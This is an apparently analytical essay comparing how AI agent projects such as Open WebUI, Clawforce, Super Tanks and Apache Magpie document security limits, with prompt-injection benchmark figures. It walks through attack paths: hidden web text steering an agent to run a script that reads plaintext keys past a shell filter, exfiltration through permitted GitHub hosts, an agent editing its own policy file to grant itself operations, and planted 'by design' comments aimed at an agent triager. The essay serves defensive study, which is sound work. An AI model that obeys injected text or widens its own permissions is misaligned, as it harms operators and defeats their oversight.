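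Open WebUI's defaults are stricter than OpenClaw's in one important respect, since an ordinary user's agent can't run commands on the server unless an administrator arranges it. But the maintainers' claim that capability is "gated, not granted by default" is too broad. According to the advisory on file contents, the built-in tools and the method models use to call them were both on by default. Ana's agent could therefore search her documents without Dora granting anything.

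The permission to create tools is also all or nothing, which makes advice to grant less hard to follow. If Ben wants to write a tool that looks up exchange rates, Dora has to give him the equivalent of shell access or have an administrator write the tool for him.

The exclusion is reasonable for the model's obedience, which no application developer controls, but less justified for defaults and permissions, which developers do control. A project can close a report as "not a vulnerability" and still treat it as evidence that a default is wrong. Open WebUI's policy partly allows for this by letting reporters privately submit problems that fall short of a vulnerability if publishing them would be irresponsible. The maintainers say they will act on these reports without issuing a CVE.

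### How often injection succeeds in 2026

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the model, the agent's task and how many times the attacker can try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to get the agent to carry out a harmful action and conceal it. Attackers could see the whole conversation, which made the task easier than planting text on a web page and waiting. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Those that worked on the most resistant models also worked on many others, at rates of 44% to 81%.

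The security company Gray Swan runs a recurring competition of this kind with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scenarios in which attackers try to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or send money. Anthropic published results from Gray Swan's benchmark when it released Claude Opus 5 in July, and *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes them. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures below come from a different test, which VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February documentation.

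| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5, same benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, same benchmark | 15 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark, same benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
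| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |

The success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p*, an attacker would succeed at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5, that gives about 3% after 15 attempts, somewhat more than the measured 2%. For Opus 4.6 at a graphical interface, eight attempts would be enough to reach 78.6%, but attackers needed up to 200. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. An operator can't tell from the average which kind of scenario her own agent resembles.

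Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in its own software. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its September model, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes low failure rates when the attack arrived directly in the chat, and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. An attack placed on the supplier's page would arrive the second way.

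Many Open WebUI operators run smaller models on their own machines, so results for the best commercial models may mislead them. *INFUSE* (2026) is a 40-task benchmark that tested models including the older GPT-4o-mini and the openly released Gemma-3-27B. Across 21,532 runs without defences, a language model judge rated 19.6% as compromised, while automatic checks flagged 15.4%. The two methods differ by about four percentage points, so small differences between published rates deserve little weight.

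These results support the maintainers' claim that injection remains possible with any model. They also show that the choice of model can change the success rate tenfold, as it does between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Operators choose the model in Open WebUI, but the entries on model output and agents don't mention this choice. The results also call into question whether prompt injection meets the register's second condition, which requires that a remaining risk be hard to exploit or confined to features an operator has turned on. Sign-in timing and token exchange meet this condition. A default installation already has a model that reads untrusted text, so prompt injection meets it only if a success rate of several percent counts as hard to exploit.

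### What makes an acceptance more than a refusal

A project that accepts a risk should tell operators who is responsible for the decision, why it is leaving the weakness in place, what can still go wrong, and what they can do about it. Naming an owner gives someone the job of reconsidering the decision when circumstances change, for example if Google begins to support introspection. Operators also need to know what can still go wrong to judge whether the project's reason applies to them.

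| Entry | Owner | Reason | Remaining exposure | Action for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in timing | Not named | Limits of the runtime and network | A measured ratio, plus the argon2 exception | None stated, though the exception implies keeping bcrypt |
| Token exchange | Not named | Compatibility with existing deployments and providers | Any valid token works without the list; the advisory describes the takeover more fully | Leave it off, or set the list |
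| Agentic risks | Not named | Nobody can make an agent's decisions reliably safe | Kinds of misuse, with no success rates | A list of available controls, with no minimum setup |

The register's main strength is that the maintainers explain their reasons in enough detail for a reader to challenge the reasoning. Open WebUI says that a core team reviews every report by hand, but no entry names a responsible person or role, or gives a date for its next review. One small consequence is that the page on agents refers readers to rule 10 of the security policy for the danger of creating tools, when that subject is now rule 9 and rule 10 is about outdated code.

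The maintainers give a better example of an operator action outside the register, in the documentation for Open WebUI's terminal. The terminal's multi-user mode gives each person a separate Linux account inside one shared container, where any account may be able to gain root access. The maintainers tell operators to use this mode only if they trust every user equally, and otherwise to give each user a separate container. The page on agents needs similar instructions, such as which tools to withhold from an agent that reads web pages and which actions should require confirmation. Dora could then compare her installation with the conditions under which the maintainers accepted the risk.

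## Small projects: warnings, bare lists and usable limitation entries

Developers of smaller agent projects often put everything they publish about security on one page, with a few lines about known limitations near the end. Some of these lines help an operator decide what to do, but others leave the operator unable to tell which asset the weakness exposes, under what condition, to whom, or what to do about it.

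A limitation entry can be short and still be usable. The small agent project miqi has the line "API keys are in plain text - use OS keyring for production", which pairs the limitation with an action the operator can take.

### Four ways to write down a weakness

Clawforce is a platform that runs several agents from one control panel. Clawforce's *Security* warns that no control fully prevents a sophisticated attack and that anyone who uses the software accepts full responsibility for the agent's actions. An operator can't learn from these warnings which setting to change.

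The page lists four "Known Limitations". API keys are stored in plain text in the configuration, login sessions don't expire automatically, the shell filter "blocks common patterns but is not exhaustive", and agent tokens are stored in the database. Only the entry on tokens includes advice, which is to rotate them after a compromise.

Much of what Ana needs is elsewhere on the Clawforce page. The keys are in `.config/agent.json`, inside the agent's own directory, and the developers recommend file permissions that keep other accounts out. By default, each agent runs in a Docker container that contains its own directory and no other agent's. The agent's file tools block access to the `.config` folder.

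Reading these parts together suggests that the weaknesses in the plaintext keys and the shell filter can combine. Suppose hidden text on the supplier's page steers Ana's agent:

1. The model uses a permitted file tool to write a short script in its workspace.
2. It runs the script with a plain command, which contains none of the pipes, redirects or outside paths that the shell filter looks for.
3. The script opens `../.config/agent.json`. The check in the file tools doesn't apply, because the script reads the file directly.

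This would presumably work if the command runs under an account that can read the file. The recommended permissions wouldn't prevent it, since they are meant to keep out other accounts. An operator who read only the four lines would have no reason to suspect this.

Missy is an agent that runs under a single user account on Linux. Its *Threat Model* begins with its assumptions: the operator is trustworthy, every input may be hostile, and nobody has tampered with Missy's code. The developers then go through eight threats, describing protections and their limits together. For example, Missy checks text against more than 250 prompt-injection patterns, but the developers warn that new techniques can get past them. They say this is why they also restrict which hosts, paths and commands the agent can use.

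Plaintext keys are one of the eight threats. Missy's developers describe how a configuration file can leak through a backup, a code repository or file sharing. Their remedy is to store the keys in an encrypted vault and keep only references to them in the configuration. They admit that somebody with root access can read the vault's key file.

The entry could still lead Ana to overestimate the vault's protection. Only her account can read the key file, but Missy normally runs under that account, as does every other program Ana starts. The developers list other processes as outside Missy's control, but they don't connect this to the vault.

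*Security Considerations* for core-agentic, a PHP package for coordinating agents in separate workspaces, numbers the main issues. For each, it gives a risk, usually with its impact or a mitigating circumstance, and a recommended fix. SEC-001 concerns API keys, which the package stored as hashes, fingerprints that can't be turned back into the key. It added no salt, the random data that stops attackers from preparing a table of hashes in advance. The developers note as a mitigation that each key has 32 random characters. If these are letters and digits, there are 62^32 possible keys, or about 2^190, far too many for any table.

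SEC-003 looks more urgent. A tool looked up plans by their short names without checking the workspace, so somebody in one workspace might have changed a plan in another if the names matched. Because core-agentic's developers explain both risks, a reader can compare them. But the fix for SEC-003 is a change to a database query, and the entry lists nothing operators could do until they have it, such as running a separate installation for each customer.

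The security page still presents all four entries as known issues, but this is out of date. According to core-agentic's *TODO.md* (2026), the developers fixed SEC-002 and SEC-003 on 29 January, the date of the security page. A March copy of the task list also lists SEC-001 as fixed that day, with only SEC-004, the lack of separate rate limits for each tool, still open. Readers can still use the identifiers to find the same issue in the security page and the task list.

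core-agentic's fix for SEC-001 also has a cost that belongs in the security page. Each key now has its own salt, so the server can't compute one hash and look it up. It goes through the active keys instead, checking each with a deliberately slow function. A large installation may find this more troublesome than the original weakness.

hyperhive gives each agent a container and its own accounts on the system's code server and chat server. In hyperhive's *Security model*, the developers write that an agent has root privileges inside its container and can read its own credentials. They limit the accounts they create, but not tokens that come from elsewhere, and they call the scope of an external token "operator-accepted risk". They tell operators to narrow such a token at the provider before handing it over.

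hyperhive's developers also explain how one of their protections depends on where the code is. On the built-in code server, an agent can propose a change, but only an operator can merge it, and the server enforces this. On GitHub, the same rule is only a convention unless the operator sets up a technical control. Ana keeps her price list on GitHub, so she can see that she would have to protect the branch herself.

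"Operator-accepted" is a generous description, though, because an operator who has never read the page hasn't accepted the risk. W3C's term for this is transferring the risk. Open WebUI's maintainers, by contrast, give their own reasons for each risk they accept.

| Entry | What it exposes | Condition | To whom | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clawforce, plaintext keys | API keys | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing in the entry; file permissions elsewhere on the page |
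| Clawforce, shell filter | Not stated | A command avoids the common patterns | Not stated | Nothing in the entry |
| Missy, plaintext keys | API keys | The configuration file leaks | Whoever obtains the file | Keep the keys in the vault |
| core-agentic, SEC-003 | Plans in another workspace | Two plans have the same short name | Somebody in a different workspace | Nothing in the entry; the fix is for developers |
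| hyperhive, external tokens | Everything the token can reach | The operator gives it to an agent | Anyone who can steer the agent | Narrow the token at the provider |

The table compares documents, so it can't rank the software. Clawforce has the barest entries of the four, but it confines each agent to a container by default. Missy has a much fuller threat model and runs under the user's own account, though with shell commands off by default. Finding out which resists attacks better would require testing the code.

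### When an empty sender list admits everyone

Clawforce's `allowFrom` setting lists the people who may message an agent through a chat service. If the list is empty, anyone can message the agent. The developers document this behavior and describe it as suitable for personal use, but tell operators to list specific accounts in production.

The description is clear, but the advice is questionable. Anyone who finds a Telegram bot's username can write to it, including a bot that Ana set up only for herself. With an empty list, a stranger could start a turn with her agent's tools. The setting can also surprise an operator who knows about access lists, because removing the last person on the list, such as a former colleague, opens the bot to everyone.

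In other projects, an empty list allows nothing. An empty list in Missy gives the agent no access to files, and an empty address list in core-agentic blocks every address once the operator has turned restrictions on. In Nanobot, an agent platform with the same `allowFrom` setting, an empty list admitted everyone up to version 0.1.4.post3. In later versions it admits nobody, and an operator who wants an open bot has to enter `"*"`.

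Nanobot's developers marked the safer default as a breaking change because a bot that relied on an empty list stops answering after the upgrade. This is inconvenient, but the operator notices at once and can fix it in a minute, whereas the owner of an accidentally open bot may notice nothing until a stranger has used it. Describing the risk isn't enough when the safer default requires only one line of configuration from the operator.

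### One line rewritten as an entry

The table below expands Clawforce's line "API keys in config are stored in plain text". It is an illustration, not the project's text. The version number is invented because the page has none, and the example keys assume an operator with Ana's setup.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | All versions up to 1.4. Each agent's keys are unencrypted in `.config/agent.json`, in that agent's directory. |
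| Who can read the file | Root, the account that owns the file, and anyone who obtains a backup of the storage folder. Shell commands in the agent's container may also be able to read it, although the file tools can't. |
| What each key permits | The model provider's key lets its holder run up charges on your account. The Telegram token lets its holder read new messages to the bot and reply as the bot. The GitHub token lets its holder do whatever you allowed when you created it. |
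| What reduces the exposure | Set the file's permissions to 600 and the storage folder's to 700. Leave the file out of backups. Give each agent its own keys, set a spending limit, and restrict the GitHub token to one repository. |
| How to check | On the host, run `stat` on the file and confirm its owner and permissions. Then put dummy keys in a test agent and run `docker exec <container> cat /agent/.config/agent.json`. If the keys appear, commands that run under the same account can read them too. |
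| What would change the status | We will mark this as reduced when the software encrypts keys by default, and as closed when shell commands also run under an account that can't obtain them. |

Encryption alone would not resolve this limitation. It would protect the keys in a stolen backup, but the agent has to decrypt them before using them, and a command running under the same account might be able to decrypt them too.

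Most of the material for this entry was already on Clawforce's page, so a small project could write a similar one in an afternoon. Operators could work out some of the content themselves, but only the developers can reliably fill in the affected versions and the conditions for closing the entry.

### Whether a public list helps attackers

Attackers can also read the entry, which includes the location of the keys. Mavaddat argues in *Should We Publish Threat Models?* that a threat model detailed enough to be useful is usually too sensitive to share. It can reveal which threats the developers prioritized and how the system behaves when a check fails. Mavaddat thinks little of value may remain if they remove those parts.

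Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that if a threat model would help attackers, the cause is probably a real vulnerability, which the developers should fix instead of hiding. They cite Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, where secrecy didn't keep out the Stuxnet malware. That example shows that secrecy can fail, but it doesn't rule out that secrecy sometimes delays attackers. They also concede that disclosing a missing or weak protection is dangerous.

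The case for publishing is stronger when the code is already public. An attacker who wants Clawforce's keys can find their location in the source, and needs to find it only once. An operator who installs a dozen packages is unlikely to read their source, and can't compensate for a weakness she doesn't know about. The Threat Modeling Manifesto (2023) group made a similar argument in a letter to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They wrote that attackers "are doing just fine without roadmaps", and that a list of remaining, transferred or accepted risks helps customers decide which protections to add. Shostack also signed this letter, so it is not an independent source.

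Some developers may be legally required to disclose risks. Kohnfelder and Shostack point to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require manufacturers to supply information about foreseeable uses that may lead to significant security risks. They say the requirement for risk assessments takes effect in late 2027. The law is aimed at manufacturers, so it may not apply to a volunteer's project.

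The argument for openness applies to design limits, such as plaintext keys or a filter that can't recognise every harmful command. These limits will remain for some time, and operators can reduce their exposure today. An unfixed, exploitable bug is different because a precise description helps attackers immediately, while most operators can do little until there is a new version. Developers should receive reports of such bugs privately, release a fix and then publish the details.

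Tenable's *Nanobot Unauthenticated WhatsApp Session Hijack via WebSocket Bridge* (2026) is an example of this procedure. The program that connected Nanobot to WhatsApp accepted network connections without a password, so an attacker who could reach it could read incoming messages and send others in the user's name. Tenable, a security company, asked Nanobot's developers for a contact on 6 February and received one on 12 February after a second attempt. The public advisory tells operators to install version 0.1.3.post7 or later. If the developers had listed "the WhatsApp bridge has no authentication" as a known limitation before the advisory came out, attackers could have learned from it where to connect.

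SEC-003 in core-agentic, a missing check between workspaces, also belonged in this private process. The developers ask outsiders not to disclose vulnerabilities until there is a patch, yet they put this one on their own list of known issues. They fixed it the day they wrote the page, which limited the harm, but operators on older versions remained exposed.

A weakness in a shell filter can be both a design limit and a bug. Clawforce's statement that its filter is not exhaustive will be true of every version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19243* (2026) records a specific way past Nanobot's list of allowed commands, rated low severity and fixed in version 0.3.0. Developers can publish the general limit, but they should still fix each reported bypass.

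### Comparing published claims with the source code

Mavaddat's other objection is harder to answer. He points out that a threat model describes what the designers intended, not necessarily what the software does, and that customers may mistake it for a guarantee. One remedy is for an outsider to compare the threat model with the code.

Aranguren and Aranguren (2026), in *Lightweight Threat Model*, did this for Super Tanks, an open-source layer that checks an agent's actions before they reach tools, files or smart-home devices. The developers had published a security policy, a system description and a risk register, and they commissioned the review from the security company 7ASecurity. In June, the two reviewers read these documents and parts of the version 3.2 source code. They had 1.35 person-days, or about 11 hours, for the whole review, including the writing.

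They found code for the main controls, and also where the protection ended:

| Control | What the reviewers found in the code | What remained unprotected or unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools | Checks of the agent's identity, role and permitted tools | Some tools and the programs that start the system are not in the public release |
| Human approval | Approvals that expire, work once and apply only to the exact request | The approval records lack the protection against tampering that other logs have |
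| Review of code the agent proposes | A scanner for dangerous patterns | Approved code runs with the installation's full privileges unless a separate sandbox confines it |
| Integrity checks | A refusal to start, or a restricted mode, if protected files have changed | Somebody who can write to the folder may be able to change the files and their checksums together |
| Audit log | Linked records that reveal later changes | The key that protects the log comes from the key that identifies agents, so one theft endangers both |

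Suppose Ana approves an upload of `prices.csv` through Super Tanks. The approval record contains a hash of the complete request, so a steered agent can't use her approval to upload her private key instead. Aranguren and Aranguren found the code for this check but didn't run the system or try to break it, so they couldn't establish that the check works under attack. They also couldn't verify that every tool in a real installation goes through the gateway, and they warn that a future tool or fallback path might bypass it.

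The reviewers also report 1,398 passing tests, but this figure comes from the project, not from their own run. They call the design "credible", but the project commissioned the review and the time was short, so that praise deserves less weight than the specific gaps they found. In 7ASecurity's *Super Tanks lightweight threat model* (2026), Super Tanks' founder, William Park, described the review as a map of where to look, not "a stamp of approval".

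Aranguren and Aranguren treat outdated documentation as a security problem because it can lead operators to overestimate or underestimate the remaining risk. They recommend that developers update the public documents whenever they add, narrow or replace a control. An outside review can't replace these updates, since it covers only the version the reviewers read. Developers can run some checks themselves, as Apache Magpie's did when they tested their draft against about 40 past items, but somebody has to repeat those checks as the code changes.

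## Apache Magpie: numbered promises, disclaimers and a rule for every report

Magpie's developers have written the most systematic of the documents compared here. Magpie is a set of skills and small programs that help open-source maintainers sort bug reports, review proposed changes, prepare releases and handle vulnerability reports. It runs on the operator's own computer inside an agent program such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, which the developers call the harness. By default, no part of Magpie accepts connections from other machines, so network scans cannot count its installations.

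Suppose Ana also maintains a small open-source library and uses Magpie to work through its bug reports. Anyone can file a report, so strangers write much of what her agent reads. The agent's tools can use a GitHub token with permission to change the library.

### The Alpha-Omega rubric

The first version of the threat model, dated 7 May 2026, covered only the skills that handle vulnerability reports. On 27 October the developers widened it to the whole framework and kept the older text as an appendix. They produced the current version on 5 November, after a member of the committee that runs the project had answered eleven open questions.

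Apache Magpie's threat model takes its structure from a rubric by Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work on open-source software. The model's nineteen numbered parts begin with the version and scope it covers, continue with inputs, attackers, promises and disclaimers, and end with the rules for answering reports and a list of open questions.

A common outline lets a researcher who has learned to read one threat model quickly find the same information in others. *Not a security issue* describes a collection of around 500 repositories with some kind of threat model file, under many names and sometimes several folders deep. Apache APISIX (2026), the threat model of a gateway that forwards web requests to other services, follows a rubric very similar to Magpie's, and Apache Groovy has nearly the same set of possible answers to a report.

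Magpie's developers had to adapt the rubric to agents. The rubric has a fixed vocabulary for the symptoms of a broken promise, including crashes, leaked information and wrong output. They dropped its terms for memory errors, which don't apply to a framework of prompts and command-line programs, and added terms for actions the operator didn't approve, skipped or weakened checks, and code that ran where it wasn't allowed to.

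The rubric doesn't guarantee sensible decisions. APISIX's sample configuration contains a fixed administrator key that anyone can read in the documentation. Its maintainers expect operators to replace the key, and they close reports about unchanged keys as misconfiguration. By default only the local machine can reach the administration interface, which limits the harm. But the project relies on a written instruction when the software could refuse to start with the published key, much as Ray relied on a warning instead of requiring a login.

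### Roles and inputs

| Role | Trust | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Trusted | Owns the machine and approves every change |
| Project configuration | Trusted | Changes only through a reviewed pull request |
| Skills from third parties | Trusted at a fixed version | The project vouches for that version by listing it |
| Model | Semi-trusted executor | Follows instructions, but outside text can steer it and it makes mistakes |
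| Model providers | Trusted with approved kinds of data | The project decides which provider may see what |
| Authors of reports, comments and mail | Untrusted | They can write whatever they like |

The list of inputs makes the term "semi-trusted executor" precise. Magpie's enforcement layer is a group of hooks and gateways outside the sandbox that decide whether a command runs and what it can reach. At this layer, the developers treat everything the model has produced as untrusted, including command text and any file the agent could have written. Ana relies on the model to do the work, but the checks on that work don't depend on the model being trustworthy. The same checks apply whether a command came from an injected instruction or an honest mistake, so nobody has to establish which it was.

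The developers list twelve kinds of input and who controls each. Text in a private tracker is untrusted because a colleague may have copied it from an outsider's report. If a response comes from GitHub over a verified connection, Ana can trust that GitHub sent it, but the text inside is still untrusted. Some skills get a second opinion from another model, and those answers are also untrusted.

Magpie's developers treat the tracker as untrusted every time a skill reads it, even if the agent wrote the text itself. Suppose a bug report containing a hidden instruction reaches Ana's tracker on Monday, and the agent copies the instruction into a summary. When a different skill reads the summary a week later, the instruction could still change the model's behavior. OpenClaw's maintainers, by contrast, declared the agent's memory files trusted.

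Some of the rules for handling input are concrete enough to test. One requires that text an attacker controls be passed to command-line programs in a file, never as part of the command. If the agent pasted a bug report between double quotes in a shell command, and the report contained `$(...)`, the shell would run any command inside the brackets. With the option `--body-file`, the program reads the report from a file and the shell never interprets it. Parameterised queries protect databases in a similar way. Passing the text through a file doesn't change its effect on the model.

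### The attackers

The May version had five attackers: a malicious reporter, a contributor trying to guess an unpublished vulnerability from public clues, a compromised software dependency, someone on the network, and a negligent insider. The insider is an unusual choice. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports about what a trusted operator does, but Magpie's developers plan for an honest colleague who pastes confidential text into a public comment or loosens the sandbox and forgets to tighten it again.

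The October rewrite added three more threats, two of them specific to this kind of software. One is a steered agent, which has read hostile text and tries to obey it. It can produce any command and write any file the sandbox permits, but it can act outside the sandbox only through the enforcement layer or with the operator's approval. The other is a hostile repository, which Ana has opened but not adopted for her work with Magpie. Its owner can put any file in it, including in places where Magpie looks for configuration, but opening it must not be enough to install the owner's code.

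The remaining attacker controls a source from which operators install Magpie. The developers keep this attacker in the model because they can't claim that a reviewer would catch a malicious change. While they work on their distribution system, they have switched off the rule that a second person must approve changes to the main branch.

Apache Magpie excludes malicious operators, malicious harnesses and model providers, attackers who already run code under the operator's account outside the agent, and anyone who can break TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections. Unlike Groovy's closed list, this leaves room for unforeseen attackers. If a report involves an attacker who is neither excluded nor among the eight in scope, it should go to a person. This addresses much of W3C's concern that assumptions can hide unforeseen attacks.

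### How the developers build a claim

Apache Magpie makes 36 numbered promises, of which nine are rated critical in severity, fourteen high, ten medium and three low. Each promise has the same parts, as these two examples show.

| Part | C-K3, on credentials | C-E6, on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Tools send credentials only over verified TLS, and do not pass them on when a redirect leads to a different site | Code that runs outside the sandbox comes only from places that neither the agent nor an opened repository can write to |
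| Condition | Eight named tools, when they contact a server on another machine | Does not cover a command that the operator approved to leave the sandbox |
| Symptom of violation | Leak: a credential travels unencrypted or to another site | Code execution: code from the agent or the repository runs outside the sandbox without approval |
| Severity | Critical | Critical |
| Source | The documentation of the tools that state it; the maintainers, November 2026, for the wider goal | The maintainers, November 2026 |

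A researcher can see from the symptom what she has to demonstrate. For C-E6, she has to show that code from the wrong place ran outside the sandbox. She doesn't need to argue about whether that is serious, because the developers have already classed credential theft, code execution outside the sandbox and the release of confidential reports as critical. A fixed scale like this might have kept OpenClaw's maintainers from rating two very similar flaws as medium in April and high in May.

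C-E6 matters because a sandbox gives little protection if something outside it runs files from inside. Suppose one of Magpie's hooks, running with Ana's full permissions, loaded a helper script from her project folder. The steered agent is allowed to write to that folder, so it could replace the script and wait for the hook to run it, without escaping the sandbox. The developers had made mistakes of this sort before, including a test program that followed links out of the sandbox. Nous Research has made no promise like C-E6 for Hermes Agent, whose hooks folder would break it because a steered model can fill that folder with programs that run at every start.

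However, if Ana approves a git command that runs outside the sandbox, and hooks in the repository run with it, the developers consider the result her own act.

Another claim, C-E5, covers what happens when a protection fails. The component that runs approved operations and the check on which models may see private mail both refuse everything if they fail, but the component that inspects commands lets them through. This helps operators decide which failures to watch for, and a researcher who finds a failed component allowing requests it should refuse can report a violation of C-E5.

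### Features that look like protections

The developers also list 17 protections they do not provide. For most of these, they name a "false friend", a feature that operators are likely to mistake for the missing protection.

One is `agent-guard`, the hook that inspects commands. It applies its rules mainly to git and GitHub commands and to some ways of starting scripts. It has no rule against a command that reads Ana's private keys, though its name suggests that it guards the computer against the agent. The warning is necessary partly because the developers promise in claim C-E1 that `agent-guard` inspects every shell command before it runs. The hook may well see every command, but someone who read only that claim would expect far more from the inspection than someone who had also read the disclaimer.

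The `egress-gateway` filters outgoing connections by destination, and only for programs that respect its proxy settings. The permitted hosts typically include GitHub, since much of Magpie's work happens there. An attacker who steers an agent could have it send stolen text to the attacker's own GitHub repository, and the gateway would allow the connection.

OpenClaw's matrix of common misreadings has the same purpose, and Apache Groovy has a list also called false friends. Groovy's list includes `SecureASTCustomizer`, a filter that rejects some kinds of code but that Groovy's maintainers say can be bypassed. These lists help people who read them, but others go by a feature's name, so a project might do better to rename a feature that sounds like a guard but isn't one.

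### What the operator has to do

For the promises to hold, the operator and her project have eight duties:

- run skills that change anything with the secure setup and with confirmation prompts on;
- read every proposed change before approving it;
- keep the sandbox away from the folders that hold credentials;
- keep the private tracker private and its list of collaborators accurate;
- give each token only the permissions its skills need, and replace tokens regularly;
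- review third-party skills before listing them, and fix their versions;
- approve each model that may see private mail, with a contract about where the data stays;
- prefer the signed release, or a fixed version from the marketplace, where the origin of the code matters.

The collaborator list must be kept accurate because Magpie's skills use it to decide whether a sender is a project member, rather than accepting the sender's claim. If Ana forgets to remove somebody from the tracker's collaborators who left two years ago, that person can still instruct her agent, and no check will catch the mistake.

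Magpie can detect a few failures itself. For example, it won't work with a tracker it recognises as public. But the developers admit that nothing detects when an operator runs Magpie with the confirmation prompts off. They don't support that configuration, and several promises depend on the prompts. A warning at the start of such a session would reach operators who have never opened the threat model.

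### Where each statement comes from

Every claim carries a provenance tag, which records the authority behind it.

| Tag | Meaning | Can it close a report? |
|---|---|---|
| `documented` | Stated in a file that the maintainers wrote, with its location | Yes |
| `maintainer` and a date | Confirmed on the record by a member of the project's committee | Yes |
| `assumption` and a question number | A cautious default that nobody has confirmed | Not under the strict policy Magpie uses |
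| `inferred` and a question number | Read from the code, or from the absence of a feature | Never |

The rule about inferred claims prevents a circular argument. Suppose someone drafting the document notices that a tool sends its token along when a server redirects it, infers that Magpie does not protect tokens during redirects, and writes this down as a disclaimer. If an inferred disclaimer were enough to close a report, the project could then dismiss a researcher's report of the leak by citing a disclaimer based on that same leak.

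The risk is greater when a model does the drafting, which may be the case here because Magpie includes skills for preparing and updating threat models. A model can write a plausible account of what a project intends on a matter nobody in the project has considered. The tags mark each unconfirmed guess as a guess, and each comes with a numbered question for the maintainers.

The current version has no inferred or assumed claims left. Of its 36 promises, 27 are documented and a maintainer has confirmed the other nine. Apache APISIX has also resolved all of its inferred claims, and usually records who confirmed each answer and when. Apache Groovy still marks its assumption that configuration reflects the operator's intentions as inferred, yet its rules call for closing reports that depend on an attacker controlling the configuration. Under Magpie's rule, the maintainers would first have to confirm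 that assumption or find a confirmed one that supports the same answer.

A tag shows who made a statement, but a documented statement can still be wrong about the code. The developers say they checked the eleven answers against the code before accepting them, but they don't say the same of the 27 promises they took from existing documentation.

### How a report gets its answer

Whoever receives a report goes through nine steps and stops at the first that applies. The developers give the example of a report that the GitLab tool follows a redirect to another host and sends the token there, allowing a network attacker to obtain it. Their example covers only the main points, so the last column below adds the rest.

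| Step | Question | Answer if yes | The redirect report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the report exactly match a known non-finding? | Close | No, the list is still empty |
| 2 | Is the component unsupported? | Close | No, the project supports the GitLab tool |
| 3 | Does the attack need an unsupported configuration? | Close | No, ordinary settings are enough |
| 4 | Did a dependency fail while Magpie used it as documented? | Close | No, the report concerns the tool's own handling of the token |
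| 5 | Does the attacker need control of a trusted input? | Close | No, the redirect arrives in a network response, whose content is untrusted |
| 6 | Does the attacker need an excluded ability? | Close | No, an attacker on the network is in the model |
| 7 | Have the developers disclaimed the property? | Close as intended behaviour | No disclaimer covers it |
| 8 | Does the report show a broken promise? | Accept as valid, or as worthwhile hardening | Yes, C-K3, with critical severity |
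| 9 | Does nothing above apply? | Record a gap in the model and escalate | Not reached |

At step 6, the developers' exclusion of attackers who can break TLS doesn't rule out this example, because the attacker doesn't need to break TLS. GitLab's server might redirect the tool to an unencrypted address, where anyone on the same network can read the token, or to a site the attacker owns. In both cases, the tool would be at fault for forwarding the token.

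If the report concerned Magpie's tool for Forgejo, another code-hosting system, C-K3 wouldn't apply. It names eight tools, and Forgejo's isn't among them because the developers have not yet confirmed the promise for every tool. No disclaimer covers the flaw either, so the report would reach step 9, where the triager can't close it and a person has to decide what the project promises. The developers must also revise the threat model whenever such a gap appears. OpenClaw's three February exclusions had no similar rule for unforeseen cases, so the outcome depended on how broadly the maintainers read a line such as "prompt injection attacks".

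The order of the steps favours closing reports. Seven questions can lead to a report's dismissal before anyone asks whether it shows a broken promise, and one carelessly worded disclaimer can cancel a promise made elsewhere. This order saves time when most reports are bad, but it makes the exclusions the part of the document where errors matter most.

The known non-findings are also worth attacking, because step 1 checks reports against them first and a false entry would suppress all later reports of the same kind. The developers consider a reporter who, after a rejection, plants a comment such as "the team agreed this is by design" in the hope that an agent will add it to the list. They therefore require each entry to cite a claim that is already in the threat model and covers the component. Someone's statement that the team agreed isn't enough, and neither is the lack of a working demonstration.

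### Testing the draft against past problems

Before publication, the developers routed about 40 items from Magpie's history through the draft "blind", presumably without looking at how each had ended. The items were issues, code changes and alerts from CodeQL, a tool that searches code for flaws. Magpie had no published advisories to include. The draft was wrong if it would have dismissed a problem that the project had fixed.

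Three exclusions failed. One concerned `vetted-ops`, which runs a fixed catalogue of approved operations for the agent. A policy file determines which skills may request which operations and which repository they affect. The developers' disclaimer said that the limits for each skill are only good practice and won't stop a determined agent, since an agent can claim to be running a different skill. The draft's wording was broad enough to include the policy file itself.

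Item 1308 was a past report that the agent could edit this file. An agent that can edit it may grant itself operations nobody approved, which is much worse than using the wrong skill's allowance. The project had fixed the problem, but under the draft the report would have stopped at step 7 as intended behaviour.

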